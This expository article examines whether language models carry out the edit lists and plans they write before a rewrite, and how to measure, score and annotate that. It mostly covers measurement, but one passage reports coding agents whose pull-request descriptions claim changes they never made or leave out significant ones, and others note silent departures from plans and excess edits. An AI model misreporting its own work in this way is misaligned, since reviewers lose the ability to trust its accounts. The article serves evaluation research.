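# Do language models carry out the edits and plans they propose?

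## What does it mean for a model to carry out its own plan?

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing its reply to a request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People often ask a model to say what it will do before it does it. A student pastes in an essay and asks for a list of improvements followed by a new version. A programmer asks for a plan to fix a bug and reads it before letting the model change the code. The list and the plan both read like promises about what the model will do next. Whether the model follows them is a separate question from whether the result is good.

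Work divided up like this is a staged workflow, in which the text produced at one step, such as a list of edits, is the input to the next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls one form of this "prompt chaining", where each call to the model processes the previous call's output. In one of the guide's examples, the model writes an outline, a check tests the outline against some criteria, and the model then writes the document from the outline. The check comes before the document is written, so the document can still depart from an outline that passed.

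People use staged workflows when they want a model to produce something long or delicate. For rewriting, the tool in *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tells the model to return small, separate suggestions, each tied to the words it would change. In critique and revision, a model writes a draft in one call and comments on it in another, repeating in a loop. Anthropic suggests literary translation as a good use of this method. In coding agents, the third major case, a model searches files, edits code and runs tests over many steps, often starting from a written plan.

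### How the list becomes input

The simplest arrangement fits into a single prompt. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used one while studying how well models hit a requested style. The user's request comes first, for example to make a text longer and more formal. The prompt then tells the model to "propose and discuss a few concrete edits you might apply", and lays out a form with two blocks: one headed "Edits", for the proposals, and below it one headed "Rewritten text". A reply might list "join the two short opening sentences" and "remove the contractions", and then give the new version. (The wording is "might apply", so even the request stops short of asking for a commitment.)

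The model fills in this form from top to bottom. For each new token it computes probabilities from all the text so far, and that text includes whatever the model has already written. By the time it reaches the second heading, its own edit list has become part of the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a notation for reasoning written before an answer, and it fits here too. Let $x$ be the request together with the source text, $r$ the edit list and $y$ the rewrite:

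$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, r)$$

The vertical bar reads "given". The second expression includes $x$, as the first does. The list can therefore influence the rewrite, but the model still has the source and the request, and it can write a good new version from those alone. No step checks the rewrite against the list or stops the process when an edit is missing. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) use the same two-stage description for models that fill in a checklist before giving a verdict, and they warn that such models can bypass the checklist and go straight from the input to the answer.

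The same holds for most coding agents, over a longer series of steps. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the plan "advisory": the model chooses each action based on its current context, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate there.

Developers can make a plan binding. In *PatchWrite* (2026), a system for editing AI-drafted manuscripts, the model's proposal is a command that names a range of lines and supplies the replacement. Software applies the command, so the proposal is itself the change. This makes failures easy to see. When the model tried to delete a faulty line by sending an empty replacement, the software rejected the command because the format cannot express a deletion. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built agents with and without binding plans. In one version,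 the executor, the part of the system that takes the actions, receives the plan as text. In the other, the kind of plan the model declares determines which program runs, and that program imposes the matching order of work. An edit list followed by a free rewrite is like the first version.

### Three questions about one rewrite

Realisation means that the final output contains what was planned. Causal dependence means that the output would have been different if the written plan had been different. Whether the output meets the user's goal is a separate question. People confuse these three in conversation because all of them hold in a good rewrite.

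An invented example pulls them apart. A user wants this notice cut to twelve words or fewer:

*The pool closes on Munday because staff need to replace the filter. Members can use the pool on Elm Street instead.*

| Edit the model lists | Rewrite it produces | What a different list would have led to | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "Munday" to "Monday" | The pool closes on Monday because staff need to replace the filter. Members can use the pool on Elm Street instead. | The same rewrite | Realisation only |
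| Delete the reason for the closure | The pool closes on Monday. Staff need to replace the filter. Members can use the pool on Elm Street instead. | The reason stays in the first sentence | Causal dependence only |
| Change "Members" to "Swimmers" | Pool closed Monday. Use the Elm Street pool instead. | The same rewrite | Goal only |

In the top row, the model does what it announced, but it would have fixed the spelling anyway, and the notice is as long as before. In the middle row, the list affected the clause about the filter, but not in the way it described. In the bottom row, the user gets a good short notice and probably won't realize that it leaves out the swimmers.

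Studies of agents make the same distinctions. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can fail by departing from a sound plan or by faithfully executing a plan that never suited the task, and that a success rate does not show which happened. They therefore score plan quality separately from plan adherence, which is how much of its declared plan an agent's actions complete. The scoring instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) likewise count a lapse in adherence regardless of its effect on the quality of the output.

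Departing from a plan can help. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write a long draft of their reasoning before they answer. They note that an answer that contradicts the draft's conclusion is sometimes better, particularly when the draft reached the right result halfway through and then abandoned it. Similarly, a model that lists its edits and then leaves out a bad one without saying so helps the user, but it hasn't fully carried out its plan.

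A match between plan and output also doesn't show that the plan caused the output. Somov and colleagues make this point about reasoning in general, noting that a model can write a plausible trace that matches its answer and still have reached the answer by a shortcut. To test whether the output depends on the plan, a researcher has to change the plan and see whether the output changes.

### Other meanings of "faithfulness"

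Many papers would describe a rewrite that follows its edit list as "faithful" to it, but the word is ambiguous because it already has two established uses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that, in research on text generation, an output is faithful when the input supports it. A summary that reports a merger the source article never mentions is unfaithful in this sense.

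Research on explaining models uses the word differently, usually following Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which counts an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its prediction. This definition compares a written explanation with the computation inside the model. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations were unfaithful in this sense. The researchers arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option (A). Models often shifted their answers toward (A), and their written reasoning typically didn't mention the pattern. The survey also reports that many researchers confuse this meaning with the older one.

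Realisation compares a plan with an output, so it differs from both of these. Suppose a model lists the edit "add a figure for the cost of the project" and carries it out by making a figure up. The rewrite now matches the list but misrepresents the source. A model can also make every edit on its list without anyone learning why it picked those edits, because the list is a claim about a text that does not exist yet and not, like an explanation, a claim about the model's computation.

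Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that existing tests of faithfulness look only at a model's output, and so measure whether the model is consistent with itself. This is a serious objection to a test of explanations, but not to a test of realisation, which is meant to measure whether two pieces of output agree.

### What an observer can see

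For the same reason, realisation is the easiest of these properties to observe. The plan and the output are both written down, so anyone can compare them with the source and look for the change. Whether the change was made is not always easy to judge, though. A text search can show whether "Swimmers" replaced "Members", but two careful readers may disagree about whether the opening now has a warmer tone, even with the text in front of them.

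Testing causal dependence takes at least one more run of the model, to see what text would have followed a different list. Checking the text against the user's goal may only require counting, if the goal is twelve words, but a goal like "make this better" has no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to score against. The internal computation is the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes billions of computations behind every word, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Sun explains that researchers assess the faithfulness of explanations through proxies because no one can watch a model's decision process directly. In Sun's experiments, improvement on one proxy did not consistently carry over to others.

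Models can plan without writing anything down, which complicates the phrase "its own plan". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models of the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model continued with "an", and the researchers found features inside it, small components of its internal activity, that represented "accountant". Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. The model had in effect settled on the noun before choosing the article. When completing rhyming couplets, however, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

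In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about a couplet's coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so their rhymes depended little on the state at the line break, even though it contained information about them.

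A hidden plan of this sort may or may not match the edit list above the rewrite. Either way, readers cannot see the hidden plan, so they can only check whether the model carried out the written one.

### Whose plan it is

A proposed edit, in the strict sense, is a change the model itself says it will make before it writes the new version. Much of the available evidence is instead about plans, instructions and critiques that came from outside the model. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of coding agents, most of them under some version of a plan set by the researchers. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) looked at the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents. Average compliance was 59.8%, but the agents always followed some instructions and never followed others.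 Critiques are even less like proposed edits, because a comment such as "The second paragraph drags" identifies a fault and leaves the model to decide what to do about it.

The rate at which models carry out supplied edits may be a poor guide to the rate for edits they propose themselves, and it is hard to say whether it would be too high or too low. A person can supply an edit that the model would never have thought of, or one it cannot make. A model's own list plausibly leans towards changes it was going to make anyway, as with "Munday", which would raise the rate even if the list had no effect. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that adding sensible extra phases to a plan could lower an agent's success when the phases did not fit the model's own way of solving problems. On the other hand, developers train models to follow users' instructions, and a list in the model's own reply may not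 have the same influence.

The same proposed edit can be a model's own plan or a user's advice, depending on where it appears. Chang and colleagues took replies that a model had written under the two-block prompt, had a model extract the proposed edits, and put those edits into fresh prompts as suggestions for how to do the rewrite. One suggestion was to combine shorter sentences into longer ones. The model had written this in the original reply as its own next step, but in the new prompt it was advice from the user, so a rewrite that followed it would be evidence about following instructions.

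## How can the carrying out of proposed edits be measured?

To measure whether a model carried out its proposed edits, an evaluator compares the source, the list of edits and the rewrite, and decides which edits the rewrite contains. Most of the tools for this come from related problems, such as scoring how well a model follows instructions or linking reviewers' comments to changes in a revised paper. They work fairly well here, but they leave several choices open, and the same rewrite can score well or badly depending on those choices.

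Take an invented case. Someone at a library asks a model to make this notice sound more professional:

*The town libary will close for two weeks in August. Folks can't borrow books during the work, but folks can return them at the side door. The café is going to stay open, and folks can read the newspapers there. We are really sorry for the trouble.*

The model proposes five edits:

1. Correct "libary" to "library".
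2. Delete "really".
3. Replace "folks" with "visitors" throughout.
4. Write out "can't" as "cannot".
5. Improve the flow.

Then it writes the new version:

*The town library will close for two weeks in August. Visitors can't borrow books during the work, but visitors can return them at the main door. The café will stay open, and folks can read the newspapers there. We are sorry for the inconvenience.*

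### Splitting the list into plan units

This step is usually harder than it is with the tidy list above. Replies to the two-block prompt came in such inconsistent formats that Chang and colleagues had to use a model to extract the edits. Some edits referred to particular parts of the text, while others only named a general strategy. A single item can also contain two plan units. For example, "fix the spelling and shorten the opening" needs to be split because the model can do one without doing the other.

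Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested whether models can predict the changes a user will ask for next. The study split each request into pairs of a target and a change. Edit 3 fits this form well, with every "folks" as the target and "visitors" as the change. The pairs can also demand more than the original request did. A paraphrase of the request should satisfy its pairs, so Kikuta had a model check whether it did and revise the pairs if it didn't.

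Developers can avoid most of this work by requiring exact edits from the start, as in *Beyond the Chat*, where even an insertion needs an anchor in the source, such as the end of a sentence. But few edits to tone fit that format.

A proposed edit such as "Improve the flow" has no clear target or change, so almost any rewrite could pass or fail it. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) handled a similar problem in peer reviews by keeping only comments that stated or implied a specific request. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used a more mechanical filter for constraints that users place on chatbots. Three judge models (models that score other models' output) decided whether responses satisfied each constraint, and *SEQUOR* dropped the constraint unless all three agreed on at least 70% of the tasks. The paper gives "Write a creative response" as an example of a constraint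 too subjective to keep.

Excluding vague edits makes the score more trustworthy, but it also means the score covers fewer of the proposed edits. A list with one spelling correction and nine vague promises could score 100% if the spelling is corrected. The score should therefore be reported with how many edits were excluded, which is one in five for the library notice.

### Finding the changes and matching them to edits

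Software can list the differences between two texts. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, used a standard programmers' tool, git diff, to sort a pair of texts into replacements, deletions, insertions and unchanged passages, and then had a model check the differences against the edit request. The library notice has seven changes:

| Change | Matching edit |
|---|---|
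| "libary" to "library" | 1 |
| "Folks" to "Visitors" | 3 |
| "folks" to "visitors" | 3 |
| "side door" to "main door" | None |
| "is going to" to "will" | None |
| "really" deleted | 2 |
| "trouble" to "inconvenience" | None |

Counts other than seven are also defensible. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' corrections to notes drafted by a model, and grouped all the changes that served one intention into a single "atomic edit". By that definition, the two replacements of "folks" are one change and the total is six. The definition is sensible, but someone has to guess the intention. "Will" and "inconvenience" may both have come from a single wish to sound formal, which would make the total five.

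Matching is harder when the model rewrites more freely. If it recasts every sentence, the software may return each sentence as one long replacement that contains several edits. Matches also aren't always one to one. In D'Arcy and colleagues' data, a review comment that led to any change in the text led to 2.1 changes on average, and occasionally one change answered several comments. They tested matching with an F1 score, which combines the share of claimed links that are right with the share of true links found. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 27.0 out of 100, and a human expert with the same information scored 70.7. Review comments are probably harder to match than a model's own edits, since they often hint at a problem without saying how to fix it. Still, the human score suggests that matching can add a good deal of error to the measurement.

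### Scoring one rewrite

Suppose $n$ plan units remain after the vague ones are gone. Give each unit $k$ a score $s_k$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). The strict realisation rate counts only the full marks:

$$R_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{number of units with } s_k = 1}{n}$$

The rate with partial credit averages the scores:

$$R_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k$$

The all-or-nothing score is 1 if every unit has $s_k = 1$, and 0 otherwise.

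For the share of unannounced changes, let $D$ be the set of differences between source and output, and $M$ the differences that match at least one proposed edit:

$$U = \frac{|D| - |M|}{|D|}$$

The library notice gets these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rate | 2 of 4 units | 50% |
| Rate with partial credit | (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 0) / 4 | 67% |
| Strict rate, counting the vague edit as a failure | 2 of 5 units | 40% |
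| All-or-nothing score | "can't" and one "folks" remain | 0 |
| Share of unannounced changes | 3 of 7 changes | 43% |

The same rewrite can be scored as carrying out two thirds, half, or two fifths of the model's plan, or as failing outright, depending on the measure.

The strict rate and the all-or-nothing score adapt two measures from *OctoBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents follow instructions by scoring each applicable checklist item 0 or 1. Other benchmarks use the same two measures under different names. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy in IFEval. Partial credit also has precedents. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, allows scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. For example, it gives 0.5 to an agent that names all ten films a user asked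 for but leaves out some of the directors. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 0 or 1 for constraints that a text either meets or doesn't, and any value from 0 to 1 for constraints it can meet to a degree. The average of the $s_k$ and the share $U$ are plain arithmetic and don't come from a particular paper. The decision to count a vague edit as a failure doesn't either.

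The half-mark scale would give edit 3 a score of 0.5 instead of 2/3 and lower the partial rate to 62.5%. The right scale depends on the purpose of the edit. If the library wants "folks" gone because it looks careless, replacing two out of three is an improvement. But strict scoring is right for an edit that replaces a person's name to keep them anonymous, since missing one of three mentions would be a failure.

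### Why the realisation rate needs a partner

The most serious fault in the rewrite is that it sends library users to the wrong door with their books. No realisation rate shows this, because the model never proposed to change the door. $U$ counts the change, but gives it the same weight as "inconvenience". Anyone about to publish the notice would find a list of the unannounced changes more useful than their share.

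The vague edit "improve the flow" can also distort $U$, because it covers nearly any change of wording. If a lenient reader matched it to the change from "is going to" to "will", $U$ would fall from 3/7 to 2/7. It therefore makes sense to leave vague edits out of the matching as well as the rate.

Neither measure works well alone. A model that returns the source unchanged makes no unannounced changes (strictly, $U$ is then 0/0, which is undefined). In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B did this in 135 of 1,024 cases. A model can also make every edit it proposed and many more. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models faulty programs for which the smallest possible repair was known. GPT-5.5 High passed the tests on 82% of tasks at the first attempt, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

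*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes coding agents had made with the agents' descriptions of them in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted to a project for review. Annotators found 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. False claims made up 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's cases, while omissions made up 52.8% of Cursor's, so measuring only one kind of failure would have ranked the two agents misleadingly.

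*When Models Edit Too Much* can measure excess editing because a minimal repair exists to compare against. A free rewrite has no such minimum, so Chang and colleagues measure side effects by scoring each text for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. These scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space, and the request sets a direction from the source text. Any movement at right angles to that direction is a side effect, and the side-effect score is that movement divided by the total movement. If a user asks only for harder reading, and the text moves 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, the total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ and the score is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. This method picks up a general drift in style that a count of separate changes might miss, but it can't detect changes in content that leave the four scores the same.

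### Averaging over many texts

There are two ways to average results over several rewrites, and *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in science, gives formulas for both. One is to calculate the rate for each text and average those rates. The other is to divide the total number of edits carried out by the total number proposed. Suppose a model carries out both edits on a list of two, and two edits on a list of eight. The average of the rates is (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%, while the pooled rate is 4/10, or 40%. The pooled rate is lower because it gives the longer list more weight. If models tend to drop a larger share of edits from long lists, the pooled rate will also be lower across a whole study.

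The all-or-nothing score is particularly sensitive to the length of the list. If a model carries out each edit with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it completes a list of five 59% of the time and a list of ten 35% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that as the number of instructions grew, the all-or-nothing score fell steadily while the score per instruction stayed relatively level. In Kikuta's prediction task, the best model matched 66% of requests with one requirement and 13% of those with three or more. Comparing two models on this score is therefore unfair if one writes longer lists, and a model could improve its score just by proposing fewer edits.

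The method of matching can matter even more than the formula. Gong and colleagues ran two automatic measures of inconsistency over the same 23,247 pull requests. One combined simple signals, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to any test files, and flagged 1.7% of the requests. The other compared the meaning of description and code using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, and flagged 60.0%. In the 600 cases that the researchers had labelled by hand, 74% of the first measure's flags were right, against 8% of the second's. The first measure still missed 45% of the cases that the annotators had marked as inconsistent.

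### Comparing with a reference edit

An older measure does without plan units altogether. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, trained a model on the edit history of Wikipedia, where editors leave short comments on their changes. The comments served as plans, and the change the editor actually made served as the right answer. Write $x$ for the source, $y^*$ for the human editor's version and $\hat{y}$ for the model's, and let $\text{diff}$ be the set of differences between two texts. Their measure, EM-Diff, is

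$$\text{EM-Diff} = \frac{|\text{diff}(x, y^*) \cap \text{diff}(x, \hat{y})|}{\max\left(|\text{diff}(x, y^*)|,\ |\text{diff}(x, \hat{y})|\right)}$$

The top counts the changes that the two versions share. The bottom takes the larger of the two totals, so both missing changes and extra ones lower the score. A model that copies its source gets 0, as it should. (SARI, another measure in the same study, averages scores for the words a model adds, deletes and keeps, and it gave copying 32.7.)

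To use EM-Diff on the library notice, someone has to supply $y^*$. Suppose an editor carries out edits 1 to 4 in full and nothing else. That makes six changes: one spelling, three replacements of "folks", one deletion and one "cannot". The model's version shares four of them, so EM-Diff is 4/7, or 57%. If a different editor instead corrects the spelling, changes "folks" to "readers" in all three places and cuts the apology, that version has five changes. It shares only the spelling correction with the model's, so EM-Diff is 1/7, or 14%. The model's edit list, rewrite and realisation rates are the same in both cases.

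Wikipedia supplies a reference because a person made the edit. A request to sound more professional or a proposal such as "shorten the apology" has no single right answer, and EM-Diff would lower the score of a model that shortened the apology differently from the editor. EM-Diff is exact and easy to compute, but in open-ended rewriting it is a poor measure of whether a model carried out a proposed edit.

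### What the model would have changed anyway

Nearly any professional-sounding rewrite of the notice would include an edit such as "use more formal words", so a realisation rate of 95% on edits like it would be weak evidence that the model follows its plans.

One remedy is a no-plan baseline. The researcher gives the model the same source and the same request, but asks for no list, and then scores that rewrite against the edits from the original list. The difference between the two rates is the part that goes beyond what the model does by default:

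$$G = R(\text{rewrite with the list}) - R(\text{rewrite without it})$$

Suppose that, without a list, the model again corrects "libary" and drops "really", but leaves "can't" and every "folks" alone. The strict rate is 2/4 with and without the list, so $G$ is zero, because the model would have made both of the fully completed edits anyway. With partial credit, the rates are 67% with the list and 50% without it, so $G$ is 17 percentage points, all from "folks". A real study would average over several no-plan rewrites, since a model can produce a different text each time.

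Related work already includes comparisons of this kind. *Langsmith* (2020), a paper on a tool for revising academic English, marked a random short span in each of 1,000 sentences, generated ten revisions of each sentence, and counted how many still contained the span word for word. It repeated the count without the marks to check whether they had an effect, and found that the system rephrased the span more often when it was marked. Schick and colleagues trained and tested a version of their model without plans. This version never saw the editor's comment, but it reached an EM-Diff of 19.8 on Wikipedia edits, about three quarters of the 26.2 reached with plans.

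Canaverde and colleagues used a no-plan test as a filter. They collected responses to 100 tasks without stating any constraint, and kept a constraint only if each judge found that at least 70% of those responses failed to satisfy it. This removes constraints like "Answer in proper English." For proposed edits, such a filter is probably too strict, because someone who approved the list wants to know whether the spelling is fixed, even if the model would have fixed it anyway. Reporting the rates with and without the plan keeps that information.

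The swapped-plan baseline answers a different worry, that the edits are so generic, or the matching so generous, that any list would seem to fit any rewrite. The researcher takes the list written for one text and scores it against the rewrite of another. Kikuta did this with predicted requests. Predictions borrowed from a randomly chosen conversation matched the user's real request 2% of the time, which shows that the judge was not waving everything through. Five stock requests, among them "Make it shorter and more concise", matched 11% of the time, and five chosen for their popularity 17%. The best model reached 47%. (Each method had five guesses per conversation.)

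A swapped-plan baseline is a weak test of very specific edits. "Correct 'libary'" will score zero on almost any other text because the word isn't there, which doesn't show whether the model would have corrected it unprompted. The no-plan baseline is better for these edits. A swapped-plan baseline also doesn't test whether the model's edits causally depend on a plan, because the swapped plan is used only for scoring and the model never sees it.

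### Edits that don't fit the scheme

The source text already satisfies some proposed edits. The library notice has 47 words, so if the model had also listed "cut the notice to under fifty words", it could have succeeded by doing nothing. Checking only the output would count that edit as done and raise the strict rate from 2/4 to 3/5, so scoring has to check the source as well. *OctoBench* leaves out conditional items whose condition never came up, and Chang and colleagues avoided asking for changes that weren't possible in a given text, because a very informal message cannot become more informal. Edits that the source already satisfies should likewise be left out, unless the rewrite undoes them. A rewrite of sixty words, for example, should be recorded as a failure.

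A list can also contain edits that contradict each other, such as "address the reader as 'you' throughout" and "refer to library users only in the third person". No rewrite can satisfy both, so the all-or-nothing score is 0 whatever the model writes. Researchers who write their own requests can prevent this, and Zeng and colleagues told the model that generated theirs to avoid contradictions. When the model under test writes the list, any contradiction is part of its output. *Control Illusion* (2025) deliberately gave models contradictory instructions and sorted the responses by whether they satisfied only the instruction with priority, only the other one, or neither, counting attempts to mix the two as neither. A pair of contradictory edits can be scored as a single unit with the same three outcomes. However, an edit list rarely ranks its items, so the score can only record which edit the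 model carried out, not whether it chose the right one.

A model may drop an edit for a good reason, as human authors do. Of the 196 review comments that D'Arcy and colleagues examined closely, authors answered 28% only in their reply to the reviewer and did not change the paper. An author might explain that the realistic dataset the reviewer wants does not exist. A model that lists edits and then rewrites the text usually has nowhere to explain what it left out, so a sensible omission looks the same as a forgotten edit.

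Suppose the model had proposed to add the library's reopening date, which the notice doesn't give. Inventing a date would score 1 and leaving it out would score 0, although the notice without the invented date would be better. Adding a separate label to the 0, such as "dropped: not in the source", would keep the omission from looking like carelessness. A model could also write "[reopening date]" for the library to fill in, which a scorer might reasonably count as half done.

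## How do people judge this when there is no correct answer?

A model proposes to make the opening of a clinic's letter warmer. It then changes "You missed your appointment on 4 May" to "We're sorry we didn't see you on 4 May." It could equally have written "We hope you're well, as we missed you on 4 May", or many other sentences. There is no single correct version to compare the edit with, so someone has to read both openings and decide whether the model did what it proposed, which researchers call annotation.

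Highly structured documents require less judgment. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tests models on revising documents stored as labelled fields, where every change has an exact address and a new value. Annotators could therefore list the correct changes in advance by checking and fixing a draft from another model. The scoring still had to allow for some variation. It checks free-form values for required keywords instead of exact wording, and annotators could mark a field as "optional" when editing it and leaving it alone were both valid. In a letter or an essay, both choices would be valid for almost every sentence.

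### A narrower question than quality

The annotator uses the plan as the standard and only has to look for the planned change in the letter, without deciding whether the letter is good.

The two judgments can differ widely. In *MEDIT*, Raheja, Alikaniotis and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct, simplify and paraphrase text in seven languages. They asked linguists who were native speakers to rate the best model's outputs on a five-point scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The linguists rated fluency, adequacy (whether the output kept the meaning) and accuracy (whether the model made the edits the instruction asked for). The table gives the share of outputs rated "Good" or "Very Good" in four of the languages.

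| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 81% | 70% |
| German | 87% | 97% | 70% |
| Japanese | 55% | 68% | 45% |
| Chinese | 70% | 73% | 17% |

Most of the Chinese outputs read well and kept their meaning, but few made the requested edits. An overall quality score would have hidden this difference. The model is old, and the instructions came from the researchers, so the numbers don't show how often current models make the edits they propose themselves. Still, the accuracy question is close to the right one. Its main weakness is the scale, since "Neutral" could mean that the model made half of the edit or that the linguist couldn't tell.

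### Marking a model against its own list

The most direct study using human judges to check whether models make the edits they propose comes from translation. In *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing*, Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues (2023) gave a model a source text and an existing translation, and told it to list "Proposed Improvements" and then write an "Improved Translation". They had no ground truth for whether the listed edits appeared in the new translation, so they asked people to judge.

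The annotators were bilingual and native speakers of the target language. They labelled 100 samples of translations between English and German, in both directions, with outputs from both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They marked each sample ALL if the new translation contained every proposed edit, PARTIAL if it contained some, and NONE if it contained none. Raunak and colleagues call the result the Edit Realization Rate.

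GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in both directions. The paper charts the shares of the three labels, but its text gives no percentages and describes the result only as a "large gap". The paper also gives no figure for agreement between annotators. GPT-4 did similarly well from English to Chinese, but was more likely to leave edits out when translating into English from either German or Chinese.

The study describes the jump between the two models as an emergent ability, meaning one that appears suddenly as models improve. Two models are too few to show that. Both are also more than three years old, so the study's lasting value is in its method and its examples. In these three, the annotators marked GPT-4's work as PARTIAL:

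| Translation before | Edits GPT-4 proposed | Translation after |
|---|---|---|
| "We wanted the ones with table tops diameter of" [a number] | Change "table tops diameter" to "tabletop diameters"; add "a" before "diameter" | "We wanted the ones with tabletop diameters of" [a number] |
| "please send me any transaction number.. or anything else that could help" | Replace the double period with a single one; add a comma after "or anything else" | "Please send me any transaction number or anything else that could help." |
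| "an error on the frame that was attempted to be covered" | Replace "error" with "blemish"; rearrange the sentence to improve fluency | "a blemish on the frame that was attempted to be concealed" |

In the tabletop sentence, the two edits conflict because "a tabletop diameters" isn't English, so GPT-4 was right to drop one of them. In the request for a transaction number, GPT-4 followed neither edit literally, since it removed both periods and added no comma. The annotator presumably gave credit for removing the double period, but another careful reader could have chosen NONE. In the sentence about the frame, GPT-4 used "blemish" but didn't make the rearrangement. It also changed "covered" to "concealed" without proposing it, and none of the three labels covers that kind of change.

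In the example the paper uses to introduce the task, GPT-4 proposes four edits to a garbled German sentence. The last is to add a comma after "Cincinnati", but the original translation already had one there.

Part of the gap between the models may come from how clearly each one writes its list of proposed changes. In the paper's example of the gap, GPT-4 proposes two exact edits and makes both, with no other changes. GPT-3.5 instead lists five complaints, such as that the word "between" "is not translated correctly in the German text". The German word, *zwischen*, was correct, and GPT-3.5 kept it. It also kept the German for "found" and "mailbox" after complaining about both. These complaints don't include a replacement, so an annotator can hardly tell what would count as carrying them out.

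The three labels also don't record how many of the proposed edits a PARTIAL rewrite contains. Suppose that each of 100 rewrites has five proposed edits, and annotators mark 60 rewrites as ALL, 35 as PARTIAL and 5 as NONE. Each PARTIAL rewrite could contain between one and four of its edits, so the realisation rate could be anywhere from 67% (335 of 500 edits) to 88% (440 of 500). Labelling each edit separately takes longer but removes this uncertainty, and researchers can still calculate the all-or-nothing score from those labels.

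### Setting up the annotation

Researchers should sample edits for annotation from the model's list of proposed edits. Many studies instead sample from the differences between two texts, which works for other questions but misses every edit the model proposed but never made.

Jeong and colleagues' study of clinical notes shows how much care good annotation takes. The researchers had one model draft summaries of hospital stays and another, GPT-5.5, revise them as a clinician might. To check that the revisions were realistic, they compared the two versions of each summary, listed the atomic edits and picked one at random, for 25 edits in all. Three nurse practitioners from a pool of eleven judged each edit, and the majority vote decided. They marked whether the edit was coherent and professionally written, with the options "Reasonable", "Unreasonable" and "Unsure", and whether its clinical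 content agreed with a summary that a clinician had written. They also explained each answer in a short comment. The 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each.

The nurses judged all 25 edits reasonable, 22 of them unanimously. But they saw only changes that GPT-5.5 had already made. If GPT-5.5 had planned a correction but not made it, the two versions would have been the same at that point, and the nurses would not have seen the omission. Neither this study nor Raheja and colleagues' study included human judgments of edits that a model had proposed for itself.

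For self-proposed edits, annotators need the source, the full list of edits and the rewrite, with one edit marked for judgment. Without the source, they can't tell that a comma was already there, and without the list, they can't see that two edits conflict. It's probably better to leave out the user's original request, because annotators who see it may judge whether the rewrite serves the user. To prevent a similar mistake, Jeong and colleagues told the nurses in their guide that "reasonable" did not mean they would personally make the change. Researchers could write in a guide for this task that "done" does not mean "improved".

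Researchers may show annotators only extracts when texts are long. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), two of the paper's authors judged whether a model's revised research papers had dealt with the issues raised in reviews. To save effort, they had GPT-5 find the paragraphs relevant to each issue in the old and new versions. This is sensible for long papers, but if a model fixes a problem in a paragraph that wasn't extracted, the annotators will record the fix as missing. There is no reason to take that risk with a one-page letter, which annotators can easily read in full.

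The labels could be "done", "partly done", "not done" and "unsure", with separate ones for edits that the source already satisfies and edits too vague to judge. Including "unsure" is useful because a forced guess looks the same as a confident answer. Kikuta also offered it when asking a person whether a predicted request would lead to the same edit as the user's real one. A study should report the rate both with and without the unsure edits in the total. If annotators mark 76 edits as done, 16 as not done and 8 as unsure, the rate is 76% with the unsure edits and 83% without them.

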